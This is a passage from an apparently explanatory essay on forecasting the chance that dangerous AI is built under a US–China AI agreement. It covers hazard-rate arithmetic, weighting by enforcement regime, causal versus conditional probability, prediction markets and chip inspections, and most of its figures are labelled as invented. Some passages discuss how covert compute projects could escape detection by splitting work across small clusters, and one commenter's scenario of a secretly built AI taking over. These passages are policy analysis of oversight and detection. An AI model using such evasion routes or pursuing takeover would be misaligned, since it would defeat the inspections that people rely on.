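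The emergency deal that the Harrises expect would be especially exposed to this. Two presidents can conclude one quickly because it doesn't need Senate approval, but a successor can leave it just as quickly. Astral Codex Ten points to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The United States left it under a new president, even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for decades. Russia suspended its part in the last of them in 2023, amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. Neither agreement ended because inspectors had discovered a secret programme, so an estimate that covers only covert projects would leave out this kind of failure.

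Political will might fade even under the same leaders. If an agreement works, no disaster happens, and the restrictions start to look unnecessary while their drawbacks remain obvious. One commenter on Plan A therefore proposes measures whose effects would last after the fear has passed. While governments are still alarmed, they would destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines those factories need, and disperse the engineering teams. The commenter estimates that rebuilding all this would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a failed agreement. The proposal would also avoid the stockpile of chips that Forethought worries about in Plan A.

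### What "over 70%" depends on

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, the commenter who wants to dismantle the chip industry says it is "over 70% likely" that espionage would uncover a covert project. That figure depends on several conditions, most of them unstated, so it is not a general estimate of how well spies would do under an AI treaty.

The commenter gave this figure for a scenario in which the great powers have already destroyed their own lithography machines. Governments willing to do that would presumably also spy on each other intensively. The commenter gives no reason to expect the same result under an ordinary agreement, let alone under a promise between two presidents who haven't ordered their intelligence services to check that it is kept.

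It also assumes that a covert project exists, which the commenter thinks is unlikely. With that much political will, he expects that neither the United States nor China would want to attempt one, and he can't see who else could run 100,000 hidden chips. But a government that tried anyway would be either unusually reckless or unusually confident of keeping the project secret. If most such governments were confident for good reason, the chance of finding a covert project could be well below 70%.

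The commenter doesn't say how long the spies would have. Assuming the yearly chance of discovery is constant, a 70% chance over ten years means only about a 21% chance in the first two. If the 70% applies to two years instead, the chance over ten years is above 99%. The two readings imply very different protection against a project that needs three years to finish.

Members must also act on what they discover. The commenter thinks they would "very likely" bomb a project they found. If that means 80%, a government that cheats faces a 56% chance of being discovered and bombed. By the deterrence formula used earlier, this deters a government only if its possible gain is less than about 1.3 times its possible loss. Whether that holds depends on how much the government fears its own superintelligence, and so on political will.

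The sceptic who expects governments to break any limit was replying to this commenter, who answered that countries sometimes keep their word out of honour, even when cheating would benefit them. The sceptic accepted this but called it a different reason. He thinks fear determines where governments set the limit, while honour, collusion and transparency determine whether they keep to it. If he is right, a covert project could be likely even when governments are very afraid, and the estimate would depend much more on the 70%.

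The regime also affects how dangerous an undiscovered project would be. One Plan A author replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, because the licensed companies would stay far ahead. In a world without a chip industry, a project with those chips might be the most advanced. He imagines such a project in 2040, a few years from automating AI research, while negotiators still disagree about how to restart legal development.

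The commenter draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. He argues that under Plan A, a secretly built AI would have huge data centres and a robot workforce to take over. Without them, its owners would have to build factories and drones where satellites could see them, and other countries could bomb these in time. He makes an exception for an AI capable enough to build an invincible army of tiny machines in a basement. The author said it wasn't obvious either way.

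A long halt would also make it harder to know how far such a project had got. MIRI is undecided about one possible remedy, in which the international authorities would run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a cheat might have. This resembles ordinary security testing, but it could also lead the authorities to build the system they were trying to prevent.

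## How can two estimates be written out and compared?

If two people give 37% and 16% for the same event, they both need to write out how they reached their figures to see where they disagree. They can do this with three inputs and a weight for each enforcement regime.

### From yearly attempts to a ten-year chance

The calculation starts with a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens if it hasn't happened yet. For the building of dangerous AI, the hazard is the product of three inputs:

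hazard = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt has sufficient means × chance that nobody stops it

A serious attempt is a project that sets out to build AI above the stated capability level without the required safeguards. It has sufficient means if its chips, people and methods would be enough to succeed. The last input is the chance that such a project reaches its goal before anyone shuts it down.

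Suppose that without an agreement there is one serious attempt every two years, or 0.5 a year. If 30% of attempts have the means and nobody stops 90% of those, the hazard is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.135. Over ten years, that makes 1.35 successful projects on average. The chance of at least one success can't be 135%, because some possible decades contain two or three successes and others none. If successes occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none in T years is e^(−hazard × T), so the chance of at least one is

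1 − e^(−hazard × T).

With a hazard of 0.135 per year, the probability over ten years is 74%. The table gives the same calculation for all four regimes. All the inputs are invented. The event is the broader one, in which anyone, including today's leading companies, builds dangerous AI.

| Regime | Serious attempts a year | Chance of sufficient means | Chance nobody stops it | Hazard | Ten-year chance |
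|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 74% |
| Unverified agreement | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.096 | 62% |
| Verified agreement among the main AI states | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.016 | 15% |
| Verified agreement also enforced on non-members | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.003 | 3% |

Inverting the formula converts a probability p over T years into a steady hazard of −ln(1 − p)/T per year, so forecasts over different periods can be compared. For example, forecasts of 10% over four years and 30% over fourteen years roughly agree, because both imply a hazard of about 0.026 per year.

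### Weighting the regimes

Nobody knows which regime a future agreement would produce, so the overall figure is an average, with each regime weighted by its probability:

P(event) = sum over regimes of P(regime) × P(event given regime)

Suppose governments have signed an agreement, and two experts accept every number in the table but disagree only about what the agreement will lead to.

| | Unverified | Verified | Also enforced on non-members | Ten-year chance |
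|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A's weights | 50% | 40% | 10% | 37% |
| Expert B's weights | 10% | 60% | 30% | 16% |

For expert A, the sum is 0.5 × 62% + 0.4 × 15% + 0.1 × 3%, or about 37%. This is more than twice expert B's estimate, although they agree about how every regime would perform. Evidence about satellites or chip smuggling would do little to bring their estimates closer. They need to discuss whether governments that sign would let inspectors in.

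Two experts can also agree on the total for different reasons. Expert C shares expert A's weights but puts the ten-year chances at 25%, 8% and 2%, which also gives 16%. Experts B and C would report the same number to a government but give it different advice, because expert B thinks that adding verification to an unverified agreement lowers the chance by 47 percentage points, while expert C thinks the reduction is 17 points.

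A forecast that doesn't assume a treaty has to include the cases with and without one, each weighted by its probability. If experts A and B both think there is a 30% chance of a treaty, their overall figures are 63% and 57%. They seem to agree closely because both figures depend mostly on the 70% chance of no treaty. Anyone who wants to know what effect experts expect a treaty to have must ask for their conditional figures.

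Published estimates rarely include all the parts. Kokotajlo's are unusually complete. He gives a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens and roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives the plan's contribution to the total chance of catastrophe, which is 0.75 to 3 percentage points. The rest comes from the 80–95% of cases without such a plan, so a reader also needs his estimate of the chance of catastrophe in those cases to calculate the total.

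### Which inputs matter most?

Changing one input at a time shows which inputs deserve more research. A hazard is the product of its three inputs, so halving any one of them halves the hazard.

| Change | Expert A's total | Expert B's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 16% |
| Halve the hazard under an unverified agreement | 25% | 14% |
| Double it | 49% | 18% |
| Halve the hazard under a verified agreement | 34% | 12% |
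| Double it | 42% | 23% |
| Halve the hazard when members also enforce on outsiders | 37% | 15% |
| Double it | 37% | 17% |

Expert A would learn most from studying what states do under promises that nobody can check, while Expert B would learn more from tests of inspection. Both totals depend on how likely the strictest regime is, but not much on the hazard under it. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the unverified agreement to the strictest regime lowers either total by about six percentage points.

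It is better to vary each input over the range its author considers plausible than to double it, because doubling isn't always possible. For example, the chance that nobody stops a project under an unverified agreement is already 80%, so it can rise by a quarter at most. The effect of better inspection also depends on the starting point. Raising the chance of stopping a project from 20% to 30% removes an eighth of the hazard, while raising it from 80% to 90% removes half.

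Changing one input at a time can also understate the effect of inspection. Suppose better inspectors halve the chance that nobody stops a project under a verified agreement. The ten-year chance that an independent actor builds dangerous AI then falls from 15% to 8%. If the higher risk of being caught also halves the number of attempts, that chance falls to 4%. Forecasters should change inputs together when they expect the same cause to affect them.

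### If only outsiders count

The narrower event is that someone other than the leading developers and their governments builds dangerous AI. Hazards are convenient here because a forecaster can estimate one for each class of actor and add them up, which doesn't work with probabilities.

For the narrower event, the leading companies and any covert projects run by their governments drop out of the count. With further invented numbers, outsiders might account for these parts of the hazards above:

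| Regime | Outsiders' hazard | Share of the total hazard | Ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.009 | 7% | 9% |
| Unverified agreement | 0.009 | 9% | 9% |
| Verified agreement among the main AI states | 0.0064 | 40% | 6% |
| Verified agreement also enforced on non-members | 0.0008 | 27% | 0.8% |

With the same weights as before, expert A's estimate is now 7% and expert B's is 5%. They disagreed mostly about whether the main AI states would restrain themselves, which hardly affects outsiders. The difference between the last two regimes matters more for this event, because only the strictest one has much effect on non-members.

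### When one step depends on another

Multiplying the inputs is valid even if they aren't independent, as long as the last one is the chance that nobody stops a project *that has sufficient means*. This chance can differ a lot from the average over all projects.

A project's size affects both its chance of having sufficient means and its chance of being stopped. Large projects are more likely to have the means, but they are also easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten found that sites become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose half of the attempts under a verified agreement are large, with a 30% chance of sufficient means and a 10% chance that nobody stops them. The other half are small, with chances of 10% and 70%. The averages are 20% and 40%, as in the table of regimes, and multiplying them gives 8%. But the share of attempts that succeed is (0.5 × 0.3 ×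 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7), or 5%, which lowers the ten-year chance from 15% to about 10%.

Skill can have the opposite effect, because a capable intelligence service is good at both obtaining chips and hiding them. If half of the attempts are skilled, with a 30% chance of obtaining chips and a 70% chance of hiding them, and the rest are clumsy, with a 10% chance of each, the averages are again 20% and 40%. But now 11% of attempts succeed, and the ten-year chance is 20%.

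Better methods would make the first example more worrying over time, because small projects that are hard to find would gain the means to succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, they monitor only the computing power that actors choose to show. Good monitoring of declared chips therefore doesn't imply a low chance of escape. Site inspections and satellite images also work less well when a project spreads its training over many small clusters. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose such a project, so the chance of escape depends on which detection methods the agreement uses.

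Published numbers may already combine two steps. The AI Futures Project's interval for hidden computing power allows for some detection, but the median in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* doesn't. A forecaster who used that interval to estimate an actor's means and then applied the full chance of detection would count some detection twice.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying several steps can make almost anything look unlikely. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, takes its main example from the 2016 American election. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which implies at most about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a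 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

Silver's low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable at the time. His likelier mistake was to base the odds for the late stages on how strong the candidate seemed in August, because a candidate who reached those stages would have proved much stronger than that. Forecasters can make the same mistake with covert projects. If a project has secretly gathered thousands of chips, it has already evaded the inspectors once, so the inspectors are probably weaker than they seemed, and forecasters should raise their estimate of the chance that the project stays hidden.

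Forecasters can also treat a stage as necessary when an actor could bypass it, for example by stealing a finished model. And most people avoid extreme answers. Suppose a forecaster splits "nobody stops it" into six steps, such as escaping detection by satellites, purchase records and informants. To reach the 40% in the table of regimes, each step needs a probability of about 86%. If 86% seems overconfident to her and she writes 70% for each step instead, the product is 12%, and the ten-year chance under a verified agreement falls from 15% to under 5%, even though she has learned nothing new about inspections.

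Yudkowsky advises against ever using the method. The blogger jefftk disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics would work (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an egregious case of the fallacy. jefftk replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going right, and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He also said he had wanted the answer to be high, and had decided beforehand what figure would persuade him to sign up. He accepts that it is really hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row. But businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage, and he thinks they do much better than they would by guessing the total.

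Those businesses have data on each stage and can correct their estimates every week, which forecasters of AI treaties can't do. Still, judging the whole at once, as Yudkowsky suggests, would hide the disagreement between experts A and B. A sensible compromise is to use few steps and also estimate the total separately.

Adding up many separate estimates can cause the reverse error. Twenty kinds of group with a modest-sounding hazard of 0.01 a year each give a ten-year chance of 86%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* observes that people rarely do this sum. They say there are many ways something could happen and leave the listener to imagine a large total. "Someone will build it anyway" is often an argument of this kind, and writing down a hazard for each group is a good way to test it.

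### Hazards and regimes that change

A constant hazard doesn't fit a world where methods improve and chip limits become less effective. If the hazard changes, the forecaster replaces hazard × T with the sum of the yearly hazards. Suppose the chance of sufficient means under a verified agreement starts at 20% and grows by 15% a year, reaching 81% after ten years. The ten-year chance is then 29%, with two-thirds of the total hazard in the last five years. A forecaster who assumed that capabilities would stay at today's level, keeping the chance of sufficient means at 20%, would estimate only 15%.

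Projects also take time, which lowers the estimate. If every project needs three years, only those that start in the first seven years can finish within ten. With the original steady hazard and no projects already under way, the chance falls from 15% to 11%.

The regime may also change. Experts A and B chose their weights on the assumption that whichever regime follows the signing lasts for ten years. If a verified agreement collapsed after five, the sum would be 5 × 0.016 + 5 × 0.135, or 0.755, and the ten-year chance would be 53%. That is much closer to the figure for no agreement than to that for a verified one, so collapse needs a separate line with its own weight.

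### When the hazard could be tiny or large

Forecasters may be unsure of a hazard by a factor of a hundred. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1 per year. The ten-year chance is then either 1% or 63%, and the overall chance is the average, 32%.

The correct method is to turn each possible hazard into a probability and then average the probabilities. Averaging the hazards first gives the wrong answer. Their geometric mean, the square root of 0.001 × 0.1, is 0.01, which gives a ten-year chance of 9.5%. This is too low. Their ordinary average, 0.0505, gives 40%, which is too high.

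*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues for paying less attention to averages. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, asking for the probabilities of six steps from the invention of human-level AI to a catastrophe caused by AI out of human control. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. The essay then took one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%. Roughly half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were above 50%.

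The results are lopsided because one low answer makes the whole product small, and no high answer can offset it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. The author compares planning for the average risk to selling trousers with 1.97 legs, the average number per person. If the risk is either negligible or terrible, a government might do better to find out which than to prepare for something in between.

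That is a good reason to publish the whole range, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of the catastrophe. For a government that has to decide before it knows which case it is in, the probability is the average across the cases. In the example with two hazards, a person who offered bets at odds based on 9.5% would expect to lose money.

The random mixing also removes the correlation between each person's answers. Imagine that one respondent gives 90% for each of six steps and another gives 30%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. If a program draws each step from either person at random, the products average only 4.7%. People who think AI is hard to control will tend to give high answers to several steps for that reason, so each person's answers should stay together.

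Combining several people's forecasts is a different problem from averaging over one person's uncertainty. One reader of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, thinks there are decent theoretical and empirical arguments for combining forecasts with the geometric mean of the odds, though the philosopher Toby Ord has objected. The choice hardly matters for experts A and B, because the geometric mean gives 25% and an ordinary average gives 26.5%. For two people who say 1% and 63%, the geometric mean gives 12% and the ordinary average gives 32%. The geometric mean also falls to zero if anyone answers 0%. The essay avoided this by changing every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

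### A published model of the same kind

Allison and Herzog used the same formula for secret nuclear weapons programmes. They describe their model as an aid to thinking, not a prediction. It weighs technologies that help a state to build and hide a bomb, such as 3D printing and AI, against technologies that help others to detect it. Each side has an index, starting in 2025 at 20 for hiding and 50 for detection. If G is the hiding index minus the detection index, the chance of detecting a programme is

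0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4G)).

The chance of detection is almost certain at the starting gap of −30, 55% when hiding and detection abilities are equal, and close to its minimum of 10% when hiding leads by 20 points. Commercial demand drives smooth improvement in hiding, while detection ability improves in jumps.

They set the rate of attempts at 0.05 a year by assuming that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance of starting a programme each year. As a check, they counted four secret programmes discovered from 1991 to 2024, two of which had begun before 1991. The other two give a rate of 0.06 a year. This is a lower limit because it leaves out undiscovered programmes.

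The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. In the cases with opportunism, actors make up to four times as many attempts once hiding is far ahead of detection.

| How fast hiding technology first doubles | Usual progress in detection | Large, early investment in detection | Usual progress, with opportunism | Large investment, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
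| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The results range from under 1% to 76%, although every case starts with the same rate of attempts. Nearly all of the 16% in the first row comes from the second half of the decade, when hiding overtakes detection. Investment in detection almost eliminates the risk if hiding improves slowly, but reduces it only a little if hiding improves fast. An agreement that relied on inspection alone might fail in the same way if AI methods improve quickly.

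Allison and Herzog also tested which inputs matter. Raising the opportunism effect from its lowest to its highest setting more than doubled the expected number of undetected programmes. Lowering the minimum chance of detection from 25% to 5% raised that number by about a quarter. They also claim that raising the minimum from 10% to 15% would halve the number when hiding improves fastest. Readers can tell this is wrong from the published formula, in which that change multiplies the number by 0.85/0.90, a fall of about 6%.

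Their model has no separate input for sufficient means, so it estimates the chance of an undetected programme, which might never produce a bomb. It also doesn't account for governments that detect a programme and fail to stop it. Anyone adapting the model to AI would have to add both, and would have much less history for estimating the rate of attempts. Opportunism is the feature most worth borrowing, because it lets the number of attempts rise when inspections weaken.

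### A template for stating an estimate

The form below has expert A's answers filled in, with an invented level of capability. Two people who complete it can find the source of their disagreement by copying one entry at a time from one form to the other and recalculating the total. If several entries differ, they should try more than one order, because the effect of each change depends on those already made.

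| Entry | Expert A's answer |
|---|---|
| Event | Anyone, including today's leading developers, builds dangerous AI without the required safeguards |
| Level of capability | AI that can do all AI research without human help |
| Period | Ten years from signing |
| Condition | The United States and China have signed an agreement |
| Weight of each regime | Unverified 50%, verified 40%, also enforced on non-members 10% |
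| Attempts × means × nobody stops it | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8; 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4; 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 |
| Change over time | None; each regime lasts the full ten years |
| Result | 37% |
| Range for the most important hazard | Half to double under an unverified agreement, giving 25% to 49% |
| Evidence that would change the answer | Both governments admit inspectors in the first year, which would move most of the unverified weight to verified |

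## What do these probabilities show, and how can they be checked?

With the invented figures used so far, expert A puts the ten-year chance that someone builds dangerous AI at 37% if governments sign an agreement and at 74% if they don't. The worlds in which governments sign usually differ in other ways from the worlds in which they don't, because whatever persuades governments to sign may also change how they behave. We therefore can't conclude from these figures alone that signing would halve the risk.

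Another invented example shows the difference between the two. Leaders may or may not be alarmed about AI, and their alarm affects both whether they sign the agreement and how careful they are regardless of it.

| | Leaders alarmed | Leaders not alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that they sign | 60% | 5% |
| Risk with an agreement | 5% | 25% |
| Risk without one | 10% | 30% |

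Governments sign in 21.5% of cases (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05), and leaders are alarmed in 84% of those. The risk given an agreement is therefore (0.18 × 5% + 0.035 × 25%) / 0.215, or about 8%. When governments don't sign, leaders are alarmed in only 15% of cases, and the risk is about 27%. The risk is 19 percentage points lower with an agreement, but signing accounts for only 5 of those points, whether or not leaders are alarmed. The other 14 come from the alarm, which makes leaders more careful with or without a treaty.

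This is the selection effect that complicated studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Better forecasting doesn't remove it, because even a perfect forecaster would answer 8% and 27%, which are the correct answers to the question.

To find the effect of signing, we have to keep the mix of leaders the same. If governments always signed, the risk would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 25%, or 19%. If they never signed, it would be 24%. Statisticians distinguish the conditional probability P(A | B) from P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if someone brings B about without changing anything that came before it. Here P(A | B) is 8% and P(A | do(B)) is 19%, so a diplomat who promised that signing would lower the risk to 8% would greatly overstate its effect.

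The same error can also make a helpful agreement look harmful. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight imagines a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions, but that voters demand when rising emissions frighten them. Emissions would then be higher in the worlds with the treaty. Governments might likewise sign an AI agreement because dangerous AI is close. Suppose the chances of signing are the same as before, but the risk in the alarmed case is 35% with an agreement and 40% without one, and in the other case it is 10% with an agreement and 15% without one. The risk is then 31% where governments sign and 19% where they don't. The agreement seems to add 12 points of risk, although it lowers the risk by 5 points in each case.

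### Asking for the effect

"How likely is it that someone builds dangerous AI by 2040 if the United States and China sign an agreement by 2030?" asks for the 8%. A question about the effect has to describe one situation and change only the agreement. For example:

*In January 2030, leaders are about as worried about AI as they are today, and negotiators have finished a text. In version 1, both governments ratify it that month. In version 2, a dispute over fishing rights ends the talks. What is the chance in each version that someone builds dangerous AI by 2040?*

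Because the fishing dispute has nothing to do with AI, an expert can't infer anything about the danger from the failure of the talks. The organisers can then repeat the question for a situation in which leaders are alarmed, and weight the answers by how likely each situation is.

They also have to choose what to hold fixed. Dynomight warns that this must include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and nothing that the decision influences. The question should therefore hold fixed how alarmed leaders were before the signing, but not how alarmed they are five years later. Inspectors' findings may have changed their alarm by then, so holding it fixed would remove part of the agreement's effect. Dynomight thinks choosing these factors correctly is usually hard and sometimes impossible.

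It is easier to ask about a signature by 2030 and projects that start afterwards. Those projects can't have caused the signature, but the leaders' alarm could still influence both, because it comes before them.

For elections, the economist Robin Hanson has suggested using only bets that count if the vote is nearly even, since luck then decides the winner. For a treaty, forecasters could estimate the chance that an independent actor builds dangerous AI if the US Senate approves the treaty by one vote, and compare it with the chance if the treaty fails by one vote. But a treaty that barely passes may have weak funding and many opponents, so the result might not apply to a popular one.

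Scenario exercises need the same care. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a workshop with the Future of Life Institute in which participants used probabilities and four scenarios for 2030 to look for the policies that would most reduce the risk from AI. Such scenarios usually differ in many ways besides policy.

### Can betting markets reveal it?

An expert can answer the question about the fishing dispute, but nobody can check the answer, because at most one version will happen. Some people therefore prefer conditional prediction markets. In one market, traders bet on whether someone builds dangerous AI, and the organiser refunds the bets if governments don't sign the agreement. In a second market, traders make the same bet, but the organiser refunds it if governments do sign.

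In one such pair of forecasts on Metaculus, eleven forecasters gave a US-China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it didn't. The first condition came true, so Metaculus resolved the first forecast as "No" and annulled the second. We therefore can't check whether 5% was reasonable, or whether the ban accounted for any of the difference between the two forecasts.

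Refunds also mean that traders must base their bets on P(A | B) to make money. In the example of the alarmed leaders, a contract that pays $1 if someone builds dangerous AI after a signing is worth 8 cents. A trader who paid 19 cents, based on the effect of signing, would lose about 11 cents on average.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help. In Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41%). The organiser flips whichever coin has the more expensive contract and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders pay more for B, because if B turns out to always land tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

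Somebody then ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. As Dynomight had predicted, traders bid B well above A before the reveal. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result but thinks the problem is avoidable. The bias arises only when traders set a price, new information appears, and somebody then uses that information to decide. He would hold the market just before the decision and let people with inside knowledge trade. If the decision date is uncertain, traders could price three options at each possible moment, which for a treaty would be signing, refusing and waiting. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that would otherwise be adopted based on market prices, since this does less harm than adopting bad ones at random.

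*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that traders can create the bias themselves. Suppose a market decides whether to build a huge, wasteful bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that only a booming country would approve the bull, they will expect more prosperity if it is approved, so the market may approve it even though everyone knows it is a waste. Deciding 5% of cases by coin toss leaves 95% of the link between approval and prosperity in place.

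The organiser could instead settle only the bets on randomly decided cases and refund the rest. Prices would then show the effects of decisions, but if officials watched the prices, companies could cheaply influence the officials by betting. In the essay's example, 1% of cases are decided randomly, and officials follow the price 80% of the time in the others. A company that wants a government contract could risk about 160 times the contract's value on pushing up the price and still break even, because its bets are refunded in 99% of cases.

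*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, which Chen and colleagues proved in 2014. Forecasters do best by being honest if every option has some chance of being selected at random and the organiser increases the rewards for less likely options in proportion. If an option with a one-in-twenty chance were selected, the reward for forecasting it would be multiplied by twenty. The result covers forecasters who care only about their reward, so it doesn't protect against the company that wants the contract.

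None of these remedies suits an AI treaty well. No government will decide by lottery whether to limit AI. Leaders also have secret intelligence that traders lack, and officials could hardly bet on it without revealing it. The treaty is also unlikely, which makes the bias worse. One reader of Dynomight's essay gives the example of a market on cancer treatments in which one option is to cut off the patient's left leg. Traders can safely pay a high price for that contract, because the doctors will amputate only if later tests show that they should. Prices conditional on an unlikely treaty would similarly reflect the unusual circumstances that produced it. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people read them as sceptically as they would a correlational study.

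### What an empty search shows

Once an agreement is in force, the most common evidence about covert projects will be that inspectors haven't found any. How reassuring that is depends on how likely they were to find one. If p is the probability of a project before the search and d the probability of detecting it, then after a search that finds nothing the probability is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

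Suppose p is 10% and five years of inspections find no project. If the inspections had an 80% chance of finding a project that existed, the probability that one exists falls to 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. If they had a 30% chance, the same result lowers it only to 0.07/0.97, or 7.2%.

A government that believes d is 80% when it is really 30% will underestimate the danger by a factor of more than three, and may cut the inspection budget because the inspectors never find anything. If it instead underestimates d, it will keep suspecting a rival that is complying, and may start its own project as insurance.

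Repeated searches that find nothing lower the probability of a covert project less than one might expect. In an earlier example, half of covert projects were careless, with a 98% chance of detection within two years, and half were careful, with a 27% chance, for an average of 63%. If the probability that a covert project exists starts at 10%, two years without a discovery lower it to 4.0%. Almost all projects still undetected by then are careful, so two more years without a discovery lower the probability only to 2.9%, assuming that careful projects face the same 27% chance again. An analyst who applied the 63% average again would report 1.5%.

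The search also provides little evidence about projects that have only just started. This matters less if chip tracking works. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors then have to find only the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began, so each year they would search the same shrinking stock again. If smuggled chips keep arriving, having found nothing three years ago may no longer be much evidence about the present.

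### What false alarms cost

Inspectors can also accuse a state that has no covert project. Suppose the chance of such a false accusation is 10% over the five years. With the same prior of 10% and d at 80%, 47% of accusations are correct (0.08/(0.08 + 0.09)). With d at 30%, only 25% are.

How sure members should be before acting on an accusation depends on the action. Let F be the harm from acting against an innocent state and M the harm from ignoring a real project. Acting is better if the probability of a project is above F/(F + M). If M is 100 and bombing an innocent data centre does 50 units of harm, members should be at least 33% sure before they bomb. An unannounced visit that does 1 unit of harm is worthwhile at a probability of 1%. If inspectors detect 90% of real projects and wrongly report one at 2% of innocent sites, a positive report raises the probability from 25% to 94%. Members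 could also have the suspect chips switched off during the inspection, which is much easier to reverse than an air strike.

Frequent false alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. In the deterrence formula, cheating brought a gain G if it succeeded and a loss L if it didn't. If an innocent state has a probability f of suffering the same loss, deterrence requires a detection probability d > (G + fL)/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 90, increasing f from zero to 10% raises the required detection probability from 10% to 19%.

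Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would prevent some wrongful punishments but make members slower to stop a real project.

### Early events that can be scored

Forecasters can check many of the inputs to a forecast of dangerous AI without waiting to see whether such AI appears, because those inputs concern events that would happen within a year or two of signing. They can state probabilities for these events in advance and compare them with what happens.

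Experts A and B disagreed mainly about whether signatories would let inspectors in. Based on the weights they gave to the different regimes, A should put the probability of admission at 50% and B at 90%. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If both governments admit inspectors in the first year, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.01, and an observer who had trusted them equally should favour B by less than two to one. If they don't, A still scores 0.25 but B scores 0.81, and the observer should favour A by five to one.

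Other early events test other inputs:

| Early event | What it tests | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missing when declarations are compared with production records | Estimates of how much computing power states can hide | Some missing chips will be broken or badly recorded |
| Results of the first unannounced inspections | Whether declarations are honest | Cheats may keep everything illegal away from declared sites |
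| Smuggling prosecutions | How many chips reach buyers illegally | More cases can mean more smuggling or better policing |
| Trial runs of verification equipment | Whether inspectors can tell what chips are computing | Volunteers may not try hard to deceive it |

A method that biologists use to count fish avoids the ambiguity of prosecutions. Suppose that customs officers find 100 illegal shipments, an intelligence service separately finds 80, and 20 appear on both lists. The intelligence service has then found a fifth of the shipments that customs found. If it finds a fifth of all shipments, its 80 shipments would be a fifth of about 400, of which the two have found 160 between them. If both tend to catch the same careless smugglers, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Even so, the estimate would be better evidence than a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion, which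 Epoch AI had to rely on in part to estimate smuggling into China.

Inspection methods can be tested without a treaty. Baker and colleagues call for voluntary pilot schemes with companies and government AI safety institutes, and for contests to break the proposed methods. A good test would be whether inspectors who see only the data passing between a cluster's chips can tell if the cluster did what its owner declared and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. A company could add undeclared work to some runs, and forecasters could predict how much of it the inspectors would notice.

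### What forecasters expect of a treaty

Forecasts of whether an agreement will be signed can be checked against what happens, and several are public. The most recent, on Metaculus, gave a 9% chance in June 2026 that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, is about a halt with serious enforcement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work.) Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* lists two older questions about any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. For comparison, Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) is about autonomous weapons.

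| Event | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China agree to limit frontier AI development | 4 June 2026 | 9% before 2029 |
| An enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI development | 25 March 2026 | 23% by the end of 2033 |
| Both countries sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 11 August 2025 | 26% before 2030, 40% before 2035, 50% before 2040 |
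| Both countries are party to such a treaty | 11 August 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| The United States signs a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 20 October 2025 | 5% before 2031 |

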